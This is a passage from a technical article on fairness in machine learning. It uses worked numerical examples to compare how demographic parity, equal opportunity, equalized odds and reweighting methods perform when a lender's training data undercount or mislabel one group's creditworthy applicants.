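One way to reach parity is to accept 75 more of the 750 people sampled from Group B, all of whom must come from the 450 with L. Each acceptance adds 7/9 of an error on average, because 8/9 of the people with L are negative and 1/9 are positive. The other way is to reject 100 of Group A's 500 people with H. Each rejection adds 0.6 of an error on average.

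| Way to close the gap | Extra errors on the sample | Accepted in the population, A and B | Correct decisions in the population, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (fair outcome) | 0 | 50% and 50% | 1,600 |
| Accept 75 people with L from Group B | 58.3 | 50% and 58.3% | 1,550 |
| Reject 100 people with H from Group A | 60 | 40% and 50% | 1,540 |

Accepting people from Group B lowers accuracy slightly less than the alternative, and no mixture of the two does better. Nothing distinguishes one person with L from another, so the model accepts one in six of those in Group B at random. In the population, it accepts 83 people with L, each with a 20% chance of repaying. This brings Group B's acceptance rate to 58.3% and lowers the bank's accuracy on that group from 80% to 75%.

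The comparison is so close that its result depends on the groups' sizes. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* shows that the most accurate classifier under parity lowers one group's threshold and raises the other's, each in inverse proportion to the group's size. Here Group B's threshold has to fall from 1/2 to 1/9 before the model accepts anyone with L. With 750 people in Group B's sample and 1,000 in Group A's, Group A's threshold rises to 0.79, just short of the 0.8 at which the model would start to reject people with H. If Group B made up more than about 50.7% of the population, the model would close the gap by rejecting people from Group A.

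*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that these thresholds depend on the distribution. The developer can compute them only from the sample's distribution. On the population, the most accurate classifier under parity would use a threshold of one half for both groups.

The figures the developer sees don't help either. The constraint lowers accuracy on the sample from 80% to 76.7%. When half of Group B's positives had the wrong label, accuracy on the recorded data fell by a similar amount, but true accuracy rose by fifteen points. Here true accuracy also falls, from 80% to 77.5%. A developer who has learned to discount accuracy on biased data would be wrong to do so in this case.

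Favier and colleagues also note that when an intervention enforces parity, it is unclear whether the new distribution of decisions has removed a bias or is affirmative action. In the example we can tell, because the population is known. The bank's decisions were fair before the constraint, and the constraint introduced a preference for Group B that nobody had chosen as a policy.

### Four fifths of Group B's positives missing

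If the sample keeps only one in five of Group B's positives (β = 1/5), the unconstrained model fails as well.

| Group B | People in the population | Positives in the sample | Negatives in the sample | Share positive in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature H | 500 | 80 | 100 | 44.4% |
| Feature L | 500 | 20 | 400 | 4.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |

Both shares are below one half, so the unconstrained model rejects all of Group B and is right about only 50% of that group in the population. Blum and Stangl give an example of the same failure in which the best classifier errs on a third of people and the sample keeps a third of Group B's positives. Among the Group B members whom that classifier would accept, the sample then contains more negatives than positives, so rejecting the whole group fits the data best.

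Parity prevents the collapse. To accept 50% of Group B's sample, the model must accept 300 of its 600 people: all 180 with H and 120 of the 420 with L, or two in seven. Each accepted person with H adds 1/9 of an error and each with L adds 19/21, for a total of 128.6 extra errors. The main alternative is to accept only Group B's people with H, who make up 30% of its sample, and to lower Group A's acceptance rate to 30% as well. That adds 140 errors, though it would become the option with fewer errors if Group B were more than 52.5% of the population. Rejecting everyone in both groups would add 300.

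In the population, the model accepts 64.3% of Group B and classifies 71.4% of the group correctly, which is far better than 50% but short of the fair classifier's 80%. Overall accuracy rises from 65% to 75.7%, while accuracy on the sample falls from 81.3% to 73.2%.

The fair classifier would have added only 20 errors on the sample, fewer than any option that satisfies parity. The developer can't choose it under parity because it accepts 50% of Group A's sample and 30% of Group B's. If the rule had allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points, the fair classifier would have been the most accurate one allowed. If half of the positives had been missing, the right allowance would have been 10 points. But a developer can't set the right allowance without knowing how severe the selection was, and someone who knows that can correct for the selection directly.

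In the invented population, the unconstrained model rejects everyone in Group B when β drops below 1/4, because selection then pushes the odds for H below 1. Parity gives an accuracy of about 72% on Group B on either side of that point, so it lowers accuracy by eight percentage points just above it and raises accuracy by 22 just below it. Parity is therefore a reasonable safeguard for someone who has no other remedy, since it loses a little accuracy when the sample is moderately distorted and prevents a much larger loss when the distortion is extreme. The case for it is weaker for a developer who can look at the unconstrained model first, because a model that rejects an entire group is easy to spot.

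The overshoot also matters to an organisation that regards parity only as a legal requirement. Regulators who apply the four-fifths rule compare an employer's actual selection rates. An employer whose model had a gap of zero on this training sample would select 50% of Group A and 64.3% of Group B. Group A's rate would then be 77.8% of Group B's, below the four-fifths threshold.

### Blum and Stangl's counterexample

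Parity can miss the fair outcome even without the noise in the invented population, where the features predict the label only 80% of the time. Blum and Stangl give a counterexample in which the best classifier never errs (η = 0) and accepts half of each group (p = 1/2), and the sample keeps half of Group B's positives (β = 1/2).

If Group B has 1,000 people, the sample then contains 250 positives and 500 negatives from that group. The perfect classifier accepts one third of the sampled people in Group B and one half of those in Group A, so it violates parity on the sample. Positives and negatives have entirely different features, so an unconstrained model can learn the boundary even if few positives remain, provided that the sample is large enough.

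To satisfy parity, the model must either accept 125 people who are certain to be negative or reject 167 from Group A who are certain to be positive. With equal group sizes, accepting the negatives causes fewer errors. The bank would then accept 62.5% of Group B in the population, and its accuracy on the group would fall from 100% to 87.5%. The variance formula is consistent with this result. Perfectly informative features raise V to 0.25, its maximum for a base rate of one half, which moves the average fair score from one half to one third.

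Blum and Stangl conclude that parity is inadequate under this kind of selection even without noise. They also say that parity has similar limitations under label bias, but the counterexample doesn't apply there, because relabelling would leave all 1,000 people in Group B's sample. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* appears to contradict the result for selection as well, because it gives conditions under which parity recovers the fair classifier. However, its proof uses the population's mix of features rather than the sample's.

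### Borderline applicants

The worked examples contain no borderline applicants, which makes the unconstrained model look better than it usually would. Suppose instead that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each of two equal-sized groups, as in the earlier variant with mislabelled data, and that the sample keeps half of Group B's positives.

The unconstrained model accepts a member of Group B only if the odds in the sample are above 1, which requires true odds above 2, or a true probability above two thirds. So it wrongly rejects everyone in Group B whose true probability is between one half and two thirds.

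| | Threshold on the true probability, A and B | Accepted in the population, A and B | Accuracy on A and B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% and 50% | 75% and 75% | 75% |
| Unconstrained model | 0.50 and 0.67 | 50% and 33.3% | 75% and 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Parity on the sample | 0.61 and 0.52 | 39.2% and 47.5% | 73.8% and 74.9% | 74.4% |

Parity improves overall accuracy here, and it treats Group B almost correctly. Most of the remaining error falls on Group A, whose data were accurate. The bank rejects people in Group A who have up to a 61% chance of repaying, while it accepts people in Group B who have at least a 52% chance.

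So parity on a selected sample doesn't always make the model less accurate, and the extra mistakes aren't always about Group B. The bank still accepts Group B at a rate about eight percentage points higher than Group A. Any classifier that equalises acceptance rates on a sample that has too few of Group B's positives must favour Group B in this way.

### Selection in the other direction

The selection ratio can also fall below 1 because Group B's negatives are overrepresented in the sample, even if no positives were discarded. This may have happened in the Dutch childcare benefits case, where "no fraud" is the favourable label and fraud cases are the negatives. A parity constraint on such data would also set the wrong target, because the share of fraudsters among non-Dutch residents would be higher in the data than in the population.

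Historical screening can push δ above 1. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that a bank learns who defaults only from applicants it approved in the past, although it will use the model on all applicants. Likewise, child welfare agencies train their risk tools on cases a caseworker decided to investigate. If the bank held Group B to a higher standard, the Group B members in its records will be unusually good borrowers.

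Suppose that past screening removed half of Group B's negatives and none of its positives, so that δ = 2. Group B's sample then has 450 people with H and 300 with L. The unconstrained model is right again, but the fair classifier accepts 60% of Group B's sample. Rejecting one in six of Group B's people with H restores parity with the fewest errors, 58.3, compared with 60 for accepting more of Group A. In the population, the bank then accepts 41.7% of Group B and 50% of Group A. Parity leaves the group that the bank used to screen more harshly worse off than it would be without a constraint.

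Kallus and Zhou call the disparity that remains after a fairness adjustment "residual unfairness". They prove that under certain conditions it harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. Their theorems concern equal opportunity. In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants, they made approval depend on an applicant's number of bank accounts and record of late payments, and set group thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity among the approved. For every threshold they chose for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been if they had used data on all applicants.

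### When the features drive the selection

Selection in that simulation depended on features and not on the label, whereas Favier and colleagues assume in their theorems that selection within a group depends only on the label. They call this assumption unrealistic and give the example of police who patrol black neighbourhoods heavily and so collect more data on the residents there than on black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods.

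Parity still misses the fair outcome without that assumption. Suppose the bank that collects its Group B records mainly at branches in poor districts has a sample of 300 people with H and 450 with L. As in the population, 80% of those with H and 20% of those with L are positive. The labels are accurate given the features, so an unconstrained model learns the right rule. But the fair classifier accepts 40% of Group B's sample, the same share as when half of the positives were missing. Parity again makes the model accept one in six people with L, so the bank again accepts 58.3% of Group B in the population.

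Pfohl and colleagues note that even when the best model for the selected sample is also the best for the full population, its average performance generally differs between the two. Acceptance rates are also averages, so they differ too, because the sample has a different mix of people than the population.

Parity on the sample is safe if entry into the sample depends only on group, because the fair classifier's acceptance rate is then the same in the sample as in the population. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) also find mixed results for fairness constraints in general in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They describe cases where enforcing fairness during training reduces performance on the population where the model will be used, and derive the exact conditions under which it produces the best model for that population.

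Favier and colleagues conclude that a developer should find out what kind of bias the data contain before imposing a constraint. This is hard to do in the most important case, because their Theorem 6.3 implies that selection can account for any difference in base rates between the groups. They also use Theorems 6.4 and 6.5 to explain why constrained models overshot in the simulation by Wick and colleagues. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) have since added controlled selection bias to real datasets in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*.

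## The case for equal opportunity instead of parity

When selection removes positives from Group B, it lowers the fair classifier's acceptance rate for the group as a whole. If every positive is equally likely to stay in the sample, the acceptance rate among the group's positives doesn't change. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among the groups' positives, so the fair classifier still satisfies it on the sample.

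In Blum and Stangl's model, a fairness constraint can lead the developer to a fair and accurate classifier or away from it, depending on which constraint the developer chooses. They therefore advise developers to match the constraint to the fault in the data "rather than looking towards universal solutions".

The table shows how many positives Group B has in each version of the invented population and what share of them the fair classifier accepts. In Group A that share is 80%.

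| Data on Group B | Positives with H | Positives with L | Share of positives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Half of the positives missing | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Four fifths of the positives missing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Half of the positives relabelled | 200 | 50 | 80% |

If half of the positives are missing from the training data, the unconstrained model is already fair and satisfies equal opportunity. Adding an equal opportunity constraint therefore changes nothing, whereas a demographic parity constraint makes the model less accurate.

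If four fifths are missing, the unconstrained model accepts 80% of the positives in Group A and none in Group B. The developer can close that gap by accepting Group B's people with H, which adds 20 errors on the sample, or by rejecting Group A's people with H, which adds 300. The developer therefore chooses the first option, which is the fair outcome. Accuracy in the population rises from 65% to 80%, compared with 75.7% under parity.

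### The recovery condition

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity works like this throughout their model, as long as the labels are not too noisy and Group B is not too large. Besides equal base rates and the same error rate η in both groups, they assume that the best classifier's errors fall evenly. Everyone it accepts has probability 1 − η of being positive, and everyone it rejects has probability η. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and data are unlimited. If the sample keeps all of Group B's negatives and a fraction β of its positives, equal opportunity recovers the fair classifier when

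(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The left side compares the fair classifier's errors on the sample with those of a model that rejects everyone, which also satisfies equal opportunity. With r = 1/2 and η = 0.2, the left side is 0.40 for β = 1/2 and 0.28 for β = 1/5. At β = 1/5, rejecting Group A's people with H adds 300 errors and rejecting Group B's removes 20. The net increase is 280 errors, or 0.28 for each of the 1,000 people with H in the population.

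In this example, the left side stays above 0.2 no matter how few positives remain. Blum and Stangl note that the condition holds for every β if η is below 1/3 and Group B is the smaller group. It can fail when labels are noisier. For example, with groups of equal size, η = 0.4 and β = 1/10, the left side is −0.07, and the model with the fewest errors on the sample rejects everyone in both groups.

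The proof first shows that a model gains nothing by making two kinds of mistake in the same group. If a model accepts some people with L and rejects some with H, it can drop four people with L and accept one more with H. The four include 0.8 positives on average, the same as the one, so the acceptance rate among positives stays the same in both the population and the sample, but the model accepts three fewer negatives. Repeating the swap leaves each group with at most one kind of mistake, and equal opportunity then requires both groups to have the same kind in the same amount. The number of errors changes linearly with that amount, so the best model must be at one end of the range: the fair classifier, the model that rejects everyone, or the model that accepts everyone.

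### Mislabelled positives

Blum and Stangl's main theorem adds label bias and lets the sample lose negatives too. Let β₀ be the keep rate of Group B's negatives, and u the probability that a positive who stays in the sample appears there as a negative. Equal opportunity recovers the fair classifier if both

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β(1 − 2u) − ηβ₀) > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₀ − ηβ(1 − 2u)) > 0.

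If the upper inequality fails, the model with the fewest errors rejects everyone, and if the lower one fails, it accepts everyone. A small Group B makes both easier to satisfy, because the accurate labels in Group A then count for more. When Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold for any amount of selection and mislabelling. In that case, the developer can use equal opportunity without knowing how severe the bias is, which is an advantage over the simple reweighting that Blum and Stangl also test, since reweighting fails for some mixtures of selection and mislabelling.

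With half of Group B's positives relabelled and nobody missing, the left sides are 0.2 and 0.7, so equal opportunity gives the fair outcome. The left side of the upper condition reaches zero when three quarters of the positives have the wrong label. Parity stops giving the fair outcome at the same point, consistent with the exact conditions that *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* gives for parity. The advantage of equal opportunity over parity in this model therefore comes from selection.

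### Equalized odds

Equalized odds also compares the groups' acceptance rates among negatives. Selection by label removes negatives evenly too, so under the same condition as equal opportunity, equalized odds recovers the fair classifier from a sample with too few of Group B's positives.

It fails under label bias because the relabelled positives count as negatives. When half of Group B's positives have the wrong label, the group has 750 recorded negatives, and 300 of them have H. The fair classifier therefore accepts 40% of the recorded negatives in Group B but 20% of those in Group A. No model can accept fewer of Group B's recorded negatives without also rejecting more of its positives, so equalising the rates with the least loss of accuracy means treating Group A worse. The resulting model accepts about 93% of people with H in Group A and 27% of those with L. Its accuracy on Group A falls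 from 80% to 70%, even though Group A's data were correct.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a model can satisfy both parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the model accepts positives and negatives at the same rate, and so does no better than chance. If a model accepts a share T of the positives and F of the negatives in both groups, it accepts bT + (1 − b)F of a group with base rate b. The parity gap is therefore the difference between the base rates multiplied by the difference between T and F.

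Bargh and colleagues assume reliable labels and don't discuss biased samples, but their arithmetic applies to any dataset. In the invented population, the base rates are equal and the fair classifier satisfies both rules. Once half of Group B's positives are missing, the sample's base rates are 1/2 and 1/3, and the fair classifier's selection rates differ by (1/2 − 1/3)(0.8 − 0.2), or 10 percentage points. A developer who insists on both rules in such a sample has to accept a classifier that doesn't predict the label.

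### Uneven noise and borderline applicants

Blum and Stangl assume that everyone the best classifier accepts has the same chance of being positive, which is unrealistic. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* relaxes this assumption in Theorem 5, letting the chance that a person's label differs from the best classifier's decision vary up to η. If the groups have equal base rates and the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, the same two inequalities still guarantee recovery. This is because nobody's true probability of being positive lies between η and 1 − η, so a group's threshold can move anywhere in that range without changing a decision. Blum and Stangl remarked that their conditions can't be weakened. Theorem 6 confirms this for even noise, where equal opportunity recovers the fair classifier if and only if both inequalities hold.

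Real populations do have people in the middle. Take the variant where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in two equal-sized groups, and the sample keeps a fraction β of Group B's positives. Because the groups are alike, equal opportunity forces the same threshold on the true probability in both. Accepting a person with true probability t adds 2t − 1 correct decisions in Group A and βt − (1 − t) in Group B's sample, so the threshold is

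t = 2/(3 + β).

For β = 1/2 this is 0.57 instead of 0.50. The model accepts 43% of each group and is right 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% under parity, 73.6% with no constraint and 75% for the fair outcome. So equal opportunity is barely more accurate than parity here. It differs from parity in how it treats the groups, since parity on the sample favours Group B.

Theorem 9 of the same paper compares the constrained model with one that may abstain in borderline cases, for instance by passing an application to a human. If the penalty is η for each abstention and 1 for each error, the best such model abstains whenever the true probability is between η and 1 − η. According to the theorem, when the two inequalities hold, the equal opportunity model makes the same decision as that model about everyone else. In the variant with β = 1/2, they hold for any η below 3/7. The equal opportunity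 model should therefore be right about everyone whose true probability is below 43% or above 57%, which agrees with the threshold of 0.57.

However, the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the paper states, because its proof relies on no applicant having a middling chance of repaying. Suppose a large Group A has applicants with a 55% chance of repaying and a small Group B has none. Accepting them raises Group A's acceptance rate among positives, and the best way to raise Group B's rate to match may be to accept people with a 10% chance. This can't happen when the groups have the same distribution of true probabilities, as in the variant.

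Many developers also use a limited class of models, such as logistic regression, which may not contain the best possible classifier. Theorem 10 covers any class, but only if the best model in the class remains the best under small distortions of the probabilities and the sample keeps positives and negatives at nearly equal rates. If half of the positives and none of the negatives were missing, that model would have to remain the best under distortions of 50%.

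### Repeated bias and the need for data

Bias can also accumulate, for example if each round of decisions produces the training data for the next. According to Theorem 12, if the same bias repeatedly removes some of Group B's negatives, the recorded probability of a favourable label in Group B tends to zero, and equal opportunity cannot recover the fair classifier in the long run.

This claim conflicts with the paper's own formula for repeated bias. If every round keeps 90% of the positives and 45% of the negatives, then relabels 10% of the remaining positives, the formula gives a recorded probability that tends to 80%. Without relabelling, n rounds with keep rates β and β₀ are equivalent to one round with keep rates βⁿ and β₀ⁿ. If both rates are below 1, Group B's terms in the recovery conditions shrink towards zero as n grows, leaving (1 − r)(1 − 2η), which is positive, so equal opportunity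 would still work on unlimited data.

Real data would run out. After ten rounds that each keep half of Group B's positives, only one in 1,024 is left. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, measured how much data recovery takes. They built software that adds a chosen bias to a dataset, trains a model on the result and compares its decisions with those of the best classifier for the unbiased data. They generated artificial data to fit Blum and Stangl's model, with three features and a different rule for each group. Group B made up 20% of the people, and 40% of labels differed from the best classifier's decision. They then deleted varying shares of Group B's positives and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalized odds, repeating each simulation 50 times. (The paper prints the recovery condition without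 its final −η, but these settings satisfy the full condition as well.)

| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier | Compared with an unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | often worse when few or a moderate number of positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | worse when 20% or less were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | better at almost every level of bias |

With 300 examples and 90% of Group B's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of Group B. Such a dataset starts with about 60 people from Group B, 30 of them positive. The deletion leaves about three positives, too few for a constraint on acceptance among positives to be reliable. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to help. Changing the thresholds after training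 gave results similar to imposing the constraint during training.

They also deleted members of Group B regardless of label. This leaves the group's label proportions intact, so any loss comes from having fewer examples. At 99% deletion, agreement on Group B fell to 69.4%. When they added label bias instead, agreement on Group B worsened as the two groups' error rates diverged, which the theory predicts for equalized odds. That result isn't evidence against equal opportunity, which they didn't test.

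### Unequal base rates and uneven selection

Equal opportunity depends on equal base rates almost as much as parity does. In the variant where only 300 members of Group B have H, the fair classifier accepts 240 of the group's 380 positives (63%), compared with 80% in Group A. Even on an accurate sample, equal opportunity makes the bank reject 105 people in Group A who have H, and accuracy falls from 80% to 76.8%. Parity would lower it to 74%.

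Akpinar and colleagues found a much larger effect under equalized odds. They trained on 30,000 examples and deleted 40% of Group B's positives, in a setting where the best classifier accepts 50% of Group B and 80% of Group A. The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42.3% of Group B, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Equal base rates are not always enough either. A bank that loses far more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan will set its threshold well above one half, and the fair classifier at that threshold may violate equal opportunity. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) examines when the most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity whatever the costs of the two kinds of error. Its condition requires the scores of true positives to have the same distribution in both groups, and the scores of true negatives to do so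 too.

The other essential assumption is that which of Group B's positives are missing doesn't depend on their features. Blum and Stangl suggest that positives may be missing "due to other options available to them". If so, the strongest candidates probably have the most options and are the most likely to be missing. Suppose half of Group B's positives are missing, and all the missing ones had H. The sample then has 150 positives with H and 100 with L, so the fair classifier accepts 60% of Group B's sampled positives. The unconstrained model is still right, because 60% of the sampled people with H are positive. Equal opportunity makes the bank reject 125 of Group A's people with H, while parity would make it accept a quarter of Group B's people with L. Accuracy falls to 76.3% under either constraint.

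When the bank collects its Group B records mainly in poor districts, equal opportunity does somewhat better than parity. The fair classifier accepts 73% of Group B's sampled positives. Enforcing equal opportunity lowers accuracy to 78.6%, while enforcing parity lowers it to 77.5%. Equal opportunity had the same weakness in Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan market, where approval also depended on features.

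One practical advantage of parity in all these cases is that nobody needs true labels to check it. Bargh and colleagues describe how Dutch researchers used it to examine how students were selected for checks on their government grants, and how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a similar test when organisations use profiling to choose people for investigation. A bank can compare its acceptance rates as soon as it has made its decisions. To check equal opportunity on the population, it would also have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

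## The case for correcting the sample first

Parity and equal opportunity both leave the biased sample unchanged and use a rule about acceptance rates to offset the bias. A more direct remedy is to make the sample resemble the population before training, and to add a constraint afterwards only if there is still a reason for one. Favier and colleagues point out that methods which reduce the parity gap during or after training don't account for selection, so they are subject to the distorted acceptance rates described earlier. A method that changes the data before training can avoid this problem.

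The usual tool is reweighting. Selection multiplies the share of people with features x, group g and label y by P(kept | x, g, y)/P(kept). Giving each of them the weight

w(x, g, y) = P(kept) / P(kept | x, g, y)

cancels that factor. With enough data, error rates and acceptance rates on the weighted sample then match those in the population. The difficulty is the denominator, which the developer has to know, estimate or assume.

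### Weighting by the inverse keep rate

Suppose only Group B's positives are missing from the sample, and each had the same chance β of staying in it. Blum and Stangl's correction weights errors on those that remain by 1/β and all other errors by 1. (The constant P(kept) scales all weights alike, so we can drop it.) This makes the weighted error an unbiased estimate of the error in the population.

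When four fifths of Group B's positives are missing from the invented population, each remaining positive is weighted by five, so the 80 with H count as 400 and the 20 with L count as 100. An unconstrained model trained on the weighted sample accepts H and rejects L, and classifies 80% of people correctly, compared with 75.7% under parity on the raw sample. The fair classifier also now satisfies parity, because it accepts 50% of each group in the weighted sample. A bank legally required to satisfy parity could therefore add the constraint after weighting without moving the model away from the fair outcome.

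Weighting by 1/β also handles borderline applicants better than equal opportunity does. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of Group B's positives are missing, weighting puts the threshold at 0.50, while equal opportunity puts it at 0.57.

Blum and Stangl add that a developer can work out β from Group A's data. Selection multiplies Group B's odds of a positive label by β, and if the base rates are equal, Group B's true odds are the same as Group A's. So if a sample has 250 positives and 500 negatives from Group B, and 500 of each from Group A, β is one half.

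They use the same idea for mislabelled positives, choosing a weight Z that makes Group B's share of positives match Group A's. If the true base rate is b and a fraction u of Group B's positives have the wrong label,

Z = (1 − b(1 − u)) / ((1 − u)(1 − b)).

With half of the positives mislabelled, Z is 3. Group B's weighted sample then has 600 positives and 300 negatives with H, and 150 positives and 450 negatives with L. These proportions still differ from the population's, because reweighting doesn't correct the wrong labels. But positives outnumber negatives only among people with H, so the model makes the right decisions. Blum and Stangl prove that this works in their model for any u below 1. At u = 0.8, for instance, Z is 9 and people with H have 720 weighted positives and 420 negatives. Parity and equal opportunity, by contrast, both fail once u exceeds 0.75.

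The correction for label bias also handles borderline applicants well when the base rate is 50%. The threshold on the true probability is then 0.50 for every mislabelling rate u, whereas under parity it is about 0.67 when half of the positives are mislabelled. At a base rate of 25% and the same mislabelling rate, the correction's threshold for Group B would be 0.60.

### Making the label independent of the group

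Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a weight to every combination of group and label:

w(g, y) = Pₛ(g) · Pₛ(y) / Pₛ(g, y).

Each combination of group and label gets a weight, which is the share of the sample it would have if label and group were independent, divided by the share it actually has. Suppose five men and five women apply for jobs, and four of the men and two of the women succeed. Each successful woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5 and each unsuccessful woman 0.67, while each successful man gets 0.75 and the unsuccessful man gets 2. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both sexes, the same as the overall rate before weighting. For learning algorithms that can't use weights, the alternative is to duplicate some examples and drop others in the same proportions.

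Applied to the invented population with half of Group B's positives missing, the weights are as follows.

| | People in the sample | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 500 | 6/7 | 428.6 |
| Group A, negative | 500 | 8/7 | 571.4 |
| Group B, positive | 250 | 9/7 | 321.4 |
| Group B, negative | 500 | 6/7 | 428.6 |

Both base rates are now 3/7. People with H make up 45.7% of each group's weighted sample, so the fair classifier satisfies parity on the weighted sample, although it had a ten-point gap on the raw one. The weighted odds of being positive are 3 for H and 3/16 for L in both groups, so an unconstrained model accepts H and rejects L.

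The weighted sample still isn't the population, where the base rate is 1/2. Favier and colleagues work out the reason. The weights multiply a group's odds by

Pₛ(g | Y = 0) / Pₛ(g | Y = 1),

which equals the odds in the whole sample divided by the group's own odds. This factor is 3/2 for Group B and 3/4 for Group A, but undoing the selection would take factors of 2 and 1. Favier and colleagues show that the weights are the exact inverse of selection bias only when the overall share of positives is the same in the sample as in the fair distribution. That would be so if the sample had also lost half of Group A's negatives. It can't be so when Group A's data are complete and the base rates are equal, because the missing positives from Group B then lower the overall share.

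Both groups end up looking as if a quarter of their positives were missing. This affects borderline applicants but not people with H or L. When the true probabilities are spread evenly and the groups are the same size, the threshold rises to 4/7, or 0.57, in both groups, the same threshold as under equal opportunity.

Kamiran and Calders's leading scenario is one of label bias, in which an employment bureau's records favour white men for senior posts. According to Favier and colleagues, the method implicitly assumes a particular selection bias instead, and its results in simulations are mixed.

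Blum and Stangl stress that reweighting data to satisfy parity is different from imposing parity on a model. The weights equalise the groups' shares of positive labels, but the model can still accept a larger share of one group than the other. In the earlier example, the fair classifier accepts 75% of Group B and 50% of Group A. The groups have equal base rates, so every weight on accurate data is 1 and the model keeps this difference, which a parity constraint would remove.

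For an organisation that must satisfy parity, this freedom is a drawback. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on their data is "likely" to discriminate less. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) calls limits on the weights of training examples a "reweighting surrogate" and notes that they give no formal guarantee about the classifier's predictions. Saini (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, uses a genetic algorithm to search for weights that lead to predictions with a good trade-off between performance and a chosen fairness measure. On eleven datasets, the evolved weights did best against other weighting methods when that measure was demographic parity. But weights tuned to a measure do not model how the sample became biased, so parity may still be measured on the wrong people.

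### Selection by features

Weights that depend only on group and label can't restore a distorted mix of features. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, consider selection that depends on features and group but, given these, not on the label. The weight is then

w(x, g) = P(kept) / P(kept | x, g).

When the bank collects its Group B records mainly in poor districts, the keep rates are 0.6 for H and 0.9 for L. The weights are therefore 1.67 and 1.11, and the weighted sample has 500 people of each kind. The fair classifier again accepts half of each group. Under Kamiran and Calders's weights, the same classifier would still show a gap of about six points.

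Du and Wu minimise the weighted error subject to a limit on the weighted parity gap. They have to estimate the selection probabilities. A developer with unlabelled data from the population can estimate the probability for each combination of features and group by dividing its count in the sample by its count in the population data. Because these estimates may be wrong, the robust version assumes only that each true probability lies within ε of its estimate. Training alternates between finding the probabilities in that range that make the model's loss largest and adjusting the model to reduce its loss under those probabilities.

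When population data isn't available, the method sorts the sample into clusters of similar people and assumes that everyone in a cluster was equally likely to be selected. It then lets the clusters' weights vary within a set distance of equal weights.

To test this, Du and Wu took biased samples from the Adult dataset, keeping 70% of people with ten or more years of education and 30% of the others. They trained logistic regressions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

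| Method | Test accuracy | Parity gap in training (points) | Parity gap in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78.8% | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Ordinary parity constraint | 76.2% | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Weighted error, unweighted constraint | 78.8% | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Weighted error and constraint | 78.2% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Weighted error and constraint, no population data | 76.8% | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The ordinary constraint appeared to work in training but mostly failed in the test. Measuring error on the corrected sample but parity on the raw one did not reduce the gap any further, so both measurements have to use the corrected sample. On Dutch census data that overrepresented married people, the gap in the test likewise fell from 9.9 points under the ordinary constraint to about 4 with both corrections.

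These experiments treat parity as a requirement and the recorded labels as correct, so they show that parity carried over to the test data, but not that the decisions became fairer in the sense of the fair-world framework. Du and Wu also claim that the robust version guarantees fairness for every distribution in the assumed range, but the problem they solve is weaker. Their method searches for the worst selection probabilities only among those that satisfy the parity constraint, so the worst case covers the loss but not the parity gap. They leave selection that depends on the label to future work.

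### When only the group proportions are wrong

A sample with the wrong group proportions but accurate data on each group does no harm when data are plentiful and the model can fit the groups separately. But real models often have to apply much the same rule to both groups, and the larger group then has the most influence on that rule. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies this case, assuming that the developer knows the population's group proportions, for example from a census.

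Let r be Group B's share of the population and rₛ its share of the sample. The developer chooses the total weight λ that Group B receives in training. Setting λ = rₛ leaves the sample unweighted, and λ = r corrects it fully. With n_A and n_B examples from the two groups, their Theorem 4.6 bounds the model's expected extra loss in the population by

C₁(λ − r)² + C₂(λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A).

The C₁ term is the bias from training for the wrong mix of people, and it grows with how strongly the two groups pull the model in different directions. The C₂ term is the variance from relying heavily on a few examples. In the paper's illustration, a minority makes up 10% of a hospital model's training data and 30% of the region it will serve. If there are 1,000 records, full correction makes each of the 100 minority records count almost four times as much as each of the other 900. This raises the variance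 term by 44%, as if the developer had only 692 equally weighted records.

The variance term is smallest at λ = rₛ and the bias term at λ = r, so the best weight lies in between:

λ* = (1 − γ)r + γrₛ, where γ = b/(C₁ + b) and b = C₂(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

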